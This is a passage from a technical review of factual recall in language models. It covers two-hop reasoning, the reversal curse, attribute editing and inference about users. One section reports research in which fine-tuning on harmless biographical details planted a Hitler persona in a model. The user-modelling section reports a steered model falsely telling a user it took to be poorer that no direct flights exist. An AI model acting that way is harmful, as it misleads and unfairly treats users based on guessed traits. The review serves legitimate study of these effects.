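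$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2} H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p_1, p_2)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the two distributions put their probability on the same tokens. The researchers nudged the vector in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder, and checked whether consistency rose. These are the success rates at the best layer:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
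|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with another song or other entity | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First step, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. In the 7B model, both steps succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. But if the two steps were unrelated, both would still succeed on about $0.71 \times 0.64 = 45\%$ of prompts, so the average result is weak evidence that the model connects them. The evidence was much stronger for some types of prompt, such as those asking for the president of a country identified by its anthem. The second test also measures only whether consistency rises, not by how much.

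In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the order in which models carry out the two steps. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models, using Patchscopes to have each model translate its own vectors into words.

At the last token of "Imagine", Patchscopes recovered the intermediate in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate first appeared there at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the answer at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5. This fits a sequence in which the model finds Lennon, moves information about him to the final position and then looks up his wife. But Patchscopes can complete a lookup itself, so the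 first step may finish later than layer 8.9.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal features for Texas on the path to the answer. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a model can use both the intermediate step, Texas, and a shortcut on the same question.

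### Swapping the intermediate

Because a single successful swap could be a lucky choice of example, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider experiment on 50 two-hop prompts. They chose each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer that matched the replacement became the top output in 70% of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the remaining trials, the J-lens vector may have captured the concept poorly, or the model may have reached its answer without the intermediate.

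The successful trials could also be due to overlap between the vectors for "spider" and "8", so the researchers compared them with direct swaps of the answers. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 has a separate intermediate step, which the outside replication didn't establish for Qwen.

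Another possibility is that the J-lens vectors are just one of many ways to push the model towards a different intermediate. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues turned to the concept directions they had made without the lens, by averaging activations over varied prompts. They split each direction into the part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors could reconstruct and everything else. The reconstructed part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. They then ran the swaps on 90 prompts:

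| What the researchers swapped | Target answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new intermediate into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, little of the effect was left. The swap changed the answers to questions about China, which doesn't follow from how the researchers built the J-lens. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model may say, so a strong effect on the word "China" itself would be unsurprising.

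A swap can show that an inserted concept is enough to change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on such concepts. To test whether the model needs them, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on sentiment classification and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, so general damage probably doesn't explain the loss on two-hop prompts. Because ten directions were removed at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

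The intermediate can also be an adjective, even one in a different language from the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long".

### One country vector, many questions

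Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's "France" vector to "China" in prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. If it had learned a separate link for each question, the same swap might have worked for capitals but not for languages.

These prompts test whether different parts of the network can use the same vector, which the spider prompt alone can't show. They don't test recall of something unmentioned, because France appears in them.

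The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs of items per question and $16 \times 12 = 192$ swaps in total. The target answer came first in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. A swap was more likely to succeed if the original activation was strongly aligned with the item's J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions the model uses for them. A failed swap on "three" therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a reusable representation of three.

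The experiment also doesn't show what the shared vector contains. In Ravfogel and colleagues' account, an entity's vector already includes its attributes, and later layers select one. A vector for China could work across all these questions because it includes "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", or because later layers use it to look up those attributes.

### Could the model be taking a shortcut?

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model used two hops. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many texts, so a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" could associate the two names without recalling John Lennon. It could also guess "Yoko Ono" from the word "performer" alone, if that is the answer to many questions about a performer's spouse.

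Biran and colleagues tested for both shortcuts by deleting part of each question. They excluded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed between 10% and 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The share of correct answers that came from shortcuts could be much higher, because the 82,020 questions include ones that the model couldn't answer at all.

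The filter can also miss a shortcut that needs the whole question. Perhaps "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together bring up "Yoko Ono" directly, even though "spouse" with only one of the other two words does not. Training on invented facts avoids this problem, because the researchers control every text in which the new names appear. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

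The success with one invented fact is strong evidence that two-hop recall is possible. If a name appears only in the new training data, the model can't have learned a direct link from it to the final answer during its original training. The failure with two invented facts shows that a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them.

Training a small model from scratch gives a possible explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on random facts about made-up entities. The training data included all the individual facts, but only some of the two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer a new combination if the second fact had appeared in training as the second step of other questions. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance however long it trained.

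Zhang and colleagues found that the intermediate formed in the lower layers in both cases, but the upper layers had learned to use it differently. When a prompt asks for a single fact, the lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to use the intermediate to find another fact. The upper layers had not learned to do this for facts that appeared only in single-fact prompts.

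The same explanation may apply to the fine-tuned models. A real fact has probably appeared in many contexts during training, including some that require combining it with other facts, while a newly invented fact has not. This is a guess, because the fine-tuned models are much larger and researchers can't control their original training data in the same way.

### When the second fact comes too late

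A model may fail to use even a fact it was trained on in many contexts if it reaches the intermediate answer too late in its layers. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could look up his wife, it can't return to them in the same pass, and the remaining layers may not be able to answer the question.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in these failures, compared with layer 8.9 when the model answered correctly. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so a late intermediate can't fully explain them.

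In their stronger test, back-patching, they saved a vector from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model processed it through the early layers again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and position.

These rates are higher than a practical method would achieve. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted the question as repaired if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and some may work by chance. Back-patching shows that more computation can often produce the answer, but the researchers had to know the answer already to tell which patch had worked.

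In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found another reason why the second step fails. They used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", whose answer is Mozart's father, Leopold. In 568 cases where all the entities were people, Llama 2 7B preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time, the intermediate entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria) 42.4% of the time, and the answer to a different one-hop question (here Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) 5.3% of the time.

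The order of the words helps explain the competition. At "mother", the model hasn't yet processed "spouse", so the vector there is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers prepare to output "Maria". In the failed cases, attention at later positions draws strongly on this vector around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers can use Maria to find Leopold, but the signal for "Maria" is already stronger. The model therefore recalls the intermediate and makes some use of it, but outputs it instead of the answer.

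To give the model more time, Yu and colleagues added "back attention". The model first processes the prompt normally. A lower layer then attends to the higher-layer vectors from that first run, and the model runs again with the result added:

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Here $h_s$ comes from the lower layer and $h_t$ from the higher layers. The matrices $W$ are the newly trained part, and $d'$ is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares. On the Mozart prompt, the addition at layer 6 drew mostly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", where the intermediate was available.

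With the original weights frozen, adding back attention raised accuracy on a two-hop dataset from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. The baseline is the original models, so some of the gain may come from training the new part on the task rather than from its access to later layers. Back attention also requires a second run, so it works around the limits of a single pass and doesn't show that one pass was enough.

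Zhang and colleagues also reused layers in their fix. They made the upper four layers of their small model share weights with the lower four, so that the same circuitry could look up both facts. The model then learned to answer all four types of two-hop question in their tests, including questions whose second fact it had seen only on its own.

Both repairs fit the idea that the second lookup needs components in the lower layers. But the two steps may overlap more than this suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that at the last token of a prompt, entities from later steps are often easier to decode than those from earlier steps, even in shallow layers. The surrounding words may make some answers likely before the model has fully identified the intermediate entity.

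Biran and colleagues' own measurements show a similar pattern. For questions answered correctly, the answer appeared at the final position in an earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate in three of their six models. In Llama 3 70B, the averages were layer 30.7 for the answer and layer 35.2 for the intermediate. The two averages may cover different questions, and the intermediate had usually appeared earlier at the first entity. Still, the model may not have to finish the first lookup at every position before it begins the second.

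### How often current models succeed

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recent open models can combine facts without writing any reasoning. The test used real facts from Wikidata, a public database, arranged in chains of one to six steps, with 200 of each length. A two-step question might ask for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The researchers excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, and scored a model only on chains for which it knew every fact.

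With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory. For chains of four or more steps, no model exceeded 12%. Some of the correct answers may still come from shortcuts, because two entities can appear together in training texts even when Wikidata has no direct link between them.

The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. In this condition, the researchers gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the models couldn't answer from memory or by picking the only plausible answer. All three correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. They can therefore follow a chain without writing it down, so their difficulty with two steps from memory must have another cause.

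The experiment shows a large advantage for facts in the prompt, but it doesn't separate two possible explanations. One is that the model recalls the intermediate late. Attention can still retrieve a fact from the prompt in a late layer, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in particular layers. The other is that the prompt contains the name of the intermediate, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

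Sonnet 4.5 did much better, answering nearly all of Gurnee and colleagues' 50 two-hop prompts correctly. But the open models were tested on different questions, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is better at two-hop recall in general. Gurnee and colleagues' spider prompt, for example, is about an animal that nearly everyone knows.

In all these results, the models answered without writing out steps. In Gurnee and colleagues' ablation experiment, removing J-lens directions did much less damage to answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the model wrote out its reasoning. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it can read that result from the text. The low scores in ImplicitHop therefore don't mean that these models fail at two-step questions in ordinary use.

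### Active but unused

A concept can also be active without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all of them. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
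|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first three kinds of question on essentially every trial, but had little effect on the last two tasks. The model needs information about the language to continue the passage in Spanish, so it must have another representation of the language that the swap didn't change. The model used the "Spanish" representation detected by the lens only when it had to name the language or reason from it.

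The same may be true of many associations with an entity. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, after the researchers removed its strongest J-lens directions, so it can answer many knowledge questions without them. Its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Whether a model needs these directions therefore seems to depend on how a question asks for a fact, as well as on whether it involves one hop or two.

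## Does naming one attribute bring up the others?

Naming an attribute can bring up others by three routes. Take the cue "spins webs" and the unmentioned attribute "eight legs":

- "Spins webs" brings up "spider", and "spider" brings up "eight legs". This route goes through an entity.
- "Spins webs" and "eight legs" often appear in the same passages, so the model links them directly, without using "spider".
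- A prompt introduces an invented animal, the blick, and mentions that it spins webs. The model has no stored facts about blicks, but it may guess that they have eight legs because most web-spinners do. This is inference about a kind of thing.

The output can be the same in all three cases, but researchers can distinguish them by making edits inside the model. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed from 8 legs to 6. A direct link would have left it at 8, so the model used the entity to answer that prompt. Direct links probably explain some of the shortcuts models take on two-hop questions.

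Recall through an entity and inference about a kind can shade into each other. If $c$ is the cue, $a$ an unmentioned attribute and $e$ any entity that fits the cue, then

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_e P(e \mid c)\, P(a \mid e)$$

"The winner of Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry" fits only Marie Curie, so the sum has one term, and a model that recalls her should predict the pronoun "she". "A winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics" fits more than 200 people, nearly all of them men, so the best guess from the group's statistics is "he". A model doesn't have to compute the sum to make this guess, since it can also learn those statistics directly from text.

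### The reversal curse

To get from one attribute to another through the entity that has both, a model must first get from the attribute to the entity's name. It can fail at this even when it has learned the same fact with the name first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* using invented people, whom the models could not have learned about before.

They used GPT-4 to write facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came first. In a second set of 30, the description always came first. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers added 30 paraphrases of each fact, fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of them and then asked about the first two sets in new wordings. These are the results for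 the largest version of GPT-3:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model that scores zero could still weakly associate the description with the name. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the models a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. By this measure, the description didn't prime the name, as there was no significant difference in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

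The models don't have a general difficulty with reversing a statement. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 can infer "B is A" without trouble. The difficulty comes from the way training stores the fact. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence with name $A$ followed by description $B$ trains it to increase

$$\log P(A) + \log P(B \mid A)$$

The reverse question depends on $P(A \mid B)$, which is not in this expression. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on the sentence changes the model's representation of $A$ to include information about $B$, but need not change its representation of $B$. This fits the evidence that enrichment takes place at the entity's name.

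If this is right, other training methods should reduce the problem, and some do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models with standard training.

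The effect is milder for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the child. It named the right celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from identifying private individuals, but Llama models without such training also did much better at naming parents than children.

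The researchers call this result tentative because they couldn't check which order was more common in GPT-4's training data. Tom Cruise also appears in far more texts than his mother does, so his name may be the better cue for reasons besides order.

The reversal curse probably matters little for common knowledge. Many texts mention spiders before webs and many mention them in the opposite order, so a model can learn the link in both directions. The risk is greater for an obscure person whose biographies nearly always begin with the name. A model may then recall several attributes when a prompt names that person, but fail to recall the person when a prompt gives the attributes.

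### Stored but out of reach

A model that can't name the entity may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to recall it from that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these two problems. They call a fact *encoded* if a model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably learned it, and *known* if the model can also answer questions about it without that context.

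One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test encoding, they gave the model the start of the Wikipedia article, up to where Paterson's name appears. The model either continued the text or answered a question about it. To test knowledge, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two were direct questions about the bassist, in different wordings, and two were reverse questions that named Paterson and asked for the band.

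The model answered each question eight times. The grade of a question, $g(q)$, is the share of its answers that were correct, leaving out the few that were only partly right or impossible to grade. The two definitions are then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one of the 2 context tasks}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all 4 questions}$$

Calderon and colleagues applied them to 2,150 facts and 13 models. They ran each model with and without "thinking", which means letting it write out intermediate text before its answer. The results for two of the strongest models were:

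| Facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is recall rather than storage. But part of the gap between what a model encodes and what it knows comes from how those terms are defined. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even if the context had not helped it at all. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real distortion should be smaller, but it's still safer to compare groups of questions that had to meet the same standard.

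The researchers compared rare and popular facts, taken from the least and most viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the encoded facts, it knew 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. These figures show that Gemini often reproduces a rare fact in its original context but misses at least one plain question about it. They don't prove that rare facts are stored almost as well as popular ones, because having to pass four questions can turn a small difference in difficulty into a large gap.

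Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reversed ones. This gap is much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found for invented people, perhaps because facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere, in both orders.

The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four possible answers. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. A one-way association could also explain it. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall the band's members from its name, find Paterson among them and pick that option, even if it never learned to go from Paterson to the band.

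Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known directly, and no more than about 20% of those that were not encoded.

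Thinking made these models' answers more consistent. This counts against the explanation that thinking helps by making answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. Calderon and colleagues think that the extra text mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored. For reverse questions, this could again work through the forward link. The model can write down the names of a few Scottish bands and check who played in each, so once it has written "Love and Money", it can use that name as a cue to recall the band's members.

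These results make it hard to interpret a model's failure to recall an entity from its description. If "formed by Bobby Paterson" doesn't bring up "Love and Money" in a single pass, the model may still have learned the fact and be able to use it when the prompt names the band.

### Can one attribute change without the others?

If the model does reach the entity, the entity's attributes might become active as one bundle or as separate pieces that the model can use independently. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RAVEL* by trying to change one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B while keeping the rest. Their entities included 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, continent, language and time zone.

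Suppose the attribute to change is the country of Paris. The researchers look for a small part of the vector at "Paris" that carries the country, and replace it with the same part of the vector at "Tokyo" in a sentence like "Tokyo is a large city". The edit has to pass two tests:

1. When the prompt asks for the country of Paris, the answer should change from "France" to "Japan". The success rate is the Cause score.
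2. When the prompt asks for the continent of Paris or the language people speak there, the answer should stay "Europe" or "French". This success rate is the Iso score, for "isolate".

The final score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would change the country but also every other attribute, so it would score about 50% at best. In practice, replacing the whole vector scored 40.5% on entities that the researchers had kept out of training. Their best method, which searched for a part of the vector that changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, scored 60.1%, still far from clean separation. These scores are averages over cities and four other types of entity.

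Some pairs of attributes were much easier to separate than others. With the best method, editing one attribute of a city had only small effects on most of the others. Language and continent could be changed independently, for example, but country and language could not, nor could latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably in the model rather than in any one method.

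Country and language may be coupled because they share part of the vector, or because the model stores only the country at "Paris" and computes the language from it in later layers. In both cases, changing "France" to "Japan" would also change "French" to "Japanese". Editing the language is a better test, because if the model derives the language from the country, it should be possible to change the language alone at a late enough layer. Huang and colleagues found that changing the part of the vector for either attribute also affected the other, which is easier to explain if the two overlap. But they might have found the country part when searching for the language part, because changing the country is an effective way of changing the language.

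How separate the attributes are also depends on the layer. The edits became fairly good at changing a city's country from layer 8 of 32, but the Iso score was only about 0.5 there. It rose to about 0.8 by layer 16, where the method worked best. Perhaps the early vector mainly identifies the city, so an edit changes which city it is, and later layers then make its attributes explicit. If so, the model Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, which treats an entity's vector as a sum of parts for its different attributes, would fit the middle layers better than the early ones.

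All of this evidence comes from prompts that name the city, in a single model from 2023, but it suggests how attributes could be linked directly. If the vectors for "French-speaking" and "France" overlap, a prompt that mentions one partly activates the other without a separate lookup. "French-speaking" should bring up "Europe" less reliably, since language and continent are easier to separate.

### Personas learned in fine-tuning

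Attributes can also bring up a whole person when they appear in the training data instead of the prompt. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and did not identify him on its own, but the model adopted his whole persona, including traits that the training examples never mentioned.

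The model can't have learned those other traits from the fine-tuning examples, so it must have linked them to the persona in its earlier training. This is strong evidence that models store a person's attributes as a connected set.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the resulting persona can appear in conversations that have nothing to do with Wagner. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any effect it has is gone when the next conversation begins. The fine-tuning result therefore isn't evidence that a prompt about Wagner activates the other attributes.

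Fine-tuning may also lead the model to the persona another way, by adjusting the weights over many steps to make the training answers more likely. A shift towards Hitler's persona makes all of the answers more likely at once. This would work even if the model had learned only the links from Hitler to his tastes, the order biographies usually use. With a prompt, the model has to get from the tastes to the person in a single pass, which the reversal curse could prevent. To test activation, a researcher would have to put the same details into a prompt for the original model and check whether the person's name becomes prominent or causal inside it. Out-of-context inference, which concerns what a model can conclude from separate training documents, is a different question.

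### Guesses about the user

Chatbot conversations contain many cues about what kind of person the user is. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, then asks for the infobox that a Wikipedia article about them would have. The model fills in the gender field with "Male". It has no stored facts about this user, so the answer must be a guess from what it has learned about people who lift weights.

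A model may also represent a user's attributes when nobody asks about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for four attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get conversations with users whose attributes were known, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play the users. They added "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation and trained probes to predict the attribute from the vector at the last token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

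*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of this accuracy requires a language model at all. The check used a simple classifier that works only with short sequences of words and letters from the conversation:

| Attribute | Probe on Llama's activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

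The role-played users evidently revealed their attributes in almost every conversation, which isn't surprising because the instructions were to make the conversation reflect the attribute. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting typical words that Llama had processed, even if Llama inferred nothing about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* points out that these accuracies can't establish that Llama has a model of its user, though it may have one.

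Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. The researchers added a direction for an attribute to the model's activations and compared its answers to 30 questions that might depend on that attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. For example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

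The model changes its answers when researchers strengthen the direction for an attribute, but an ordinary conversation may not activate that direction strongly enough to have this effect. Chen and colleagues got the most effective directions from probes trained on the end of the user's message, which were slightly less accurate than probes trained on an added sentence. The part of the activations where an attribute is easiest to read may therefore not be the part that most affects the answer.

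Real users are harder to classify. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people whose demographics are known. When asked to guess these demographics from the conversation, the model Kimi did better than a baseline of always choosing the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Even for gender, it scored only 58.6 against the baseline's 49.8, and for education it scored 33.0 against 59.7. Probes on Gemma and Llama did beat the baseline in some later layers for nearly all the attributes, so the activations may contain clues that a model doesn't use when asked to guess. Longer or more personal texts seem to reveal more. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models can infer personal attributes from public Reddit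 profiles with high accuracy.

Probes trained on explicit statements may also miss what a model infers on its own. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that began with a clear cue about the user. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test. The comparison favours this second group, because the labels for natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and only this group had trained on such labels. Still, the results suggest that a model can represent a stated attribute differently from an inferred one.

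Holmov and colleagues also tested whether changing one inferred attribute changes others. They compressed the model's information about the user into 128 numbers, edited one of 13 attributes and wrote the result back into the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the target attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit. But it also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes on average. Some of these changes may reflect real links between attributes, such as education and income, while others may only reflect an imprecise edit. The average can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show whether closely related attributes changed more than unrelated ones.

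### Cues that add up

Inferences about users can affect a model's recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap", and the other used neutral phrases instead. Neither named a group, and both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

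The researchers tested nine groups in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the film recommendations significantly in all five models, while hints that the user was White changed them significantly in none. Perhaps the models' default recommendations are already close to those they associate with White users.

The researchers measured how much the models' activations at the end of the request differed between the two conversations. Larger differences generally went with larger changes in the recommended films. For the two kinds of hint that affected every model, the correlation with the change in the films' plot descriptions ranged from 0.39 to 0.82. In the models where the researchers tried it, removing the difference in activations could also suppress the change in recommendations, so the difference has a causal role.

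When a conversation hinted at two attributes, such as race and age, the internal difference was close to the sum of the differences for each hint alone. But the films' descriptions changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. This makes sense if both attributes are active but have to share five places on a list. The output can therefore understate what is active inside the model.

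However, "Kwanzaa" could bring up films about Black families directly, as "koala" brings up "eucalyptus", without the model inferring anything about the user. A direct link and an inference about the user would lead to similar films, and removing the internal difference would suppress both. A researcher could separate them by having the user say that a neighbour celebrates Kwanzaa and then ask for films for himself. A direct link would still change the list, while an inference about the user should have much less effect.

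*DAIQ* (2025) found that models often assign demographic attributes to the writer of a single question. The rate was stable across repeated runs and temperature settings, which suggests that the guesses come from learned associations rather than random sampling.

### Stereotypes and individuals

Psychologists study similar associations in people as implicit bias. In the Implicit Association Test, for example, people sort words into pairs of categories, and faster reactions suggest a stronger association. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) adapted the idea to language models. They asked models for free associations with many cue words and joined the answers into a network. They then simulated spreading activation on the network to estimate how strongly one word primes another. They could build the same kind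 of network from people's answers, which let them compare models with humans directly.

They compared models' and people's associations with gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, and found both similarities and differences. However, the activation spreads through a network the researchers built, not through the model itself. The network shows which associations a model produces when prompted, and Schiekiera and colleagues found that free associations match a model's internal similarities only weakly. A strong link between a group and a trait in such a network is therefore a reason to look for the trait inside the model, but it doesn't prove that mentioning the group activates the trait there.

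A stereotype can be wrong about a group, and even an accurate statistic about the group can be wrong about a particular member. "Male" may be the best guess for a user who lifts heavy weights, but that guess is based on people who lift heavy weights in general, not on information about that user's gender. When a model recalls that Merkel holds a doctorate in chemistry, it is using a fact it learned from texts about her.

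When a model correctly states a named person's nationality, it may have recalled the fact or guessed it from the name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* cites evidence that models associate personal names with demographic groups. People who don't fit these associations are therefore the best test of recall. For example, the mountaineer Reinhold Messner has a German name but is Italian. A model that relied on his name would probably call him German or Austrian, so "Italian" is much better evidence that it has learned something about Messner himself.

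## When is an association a hallucination?

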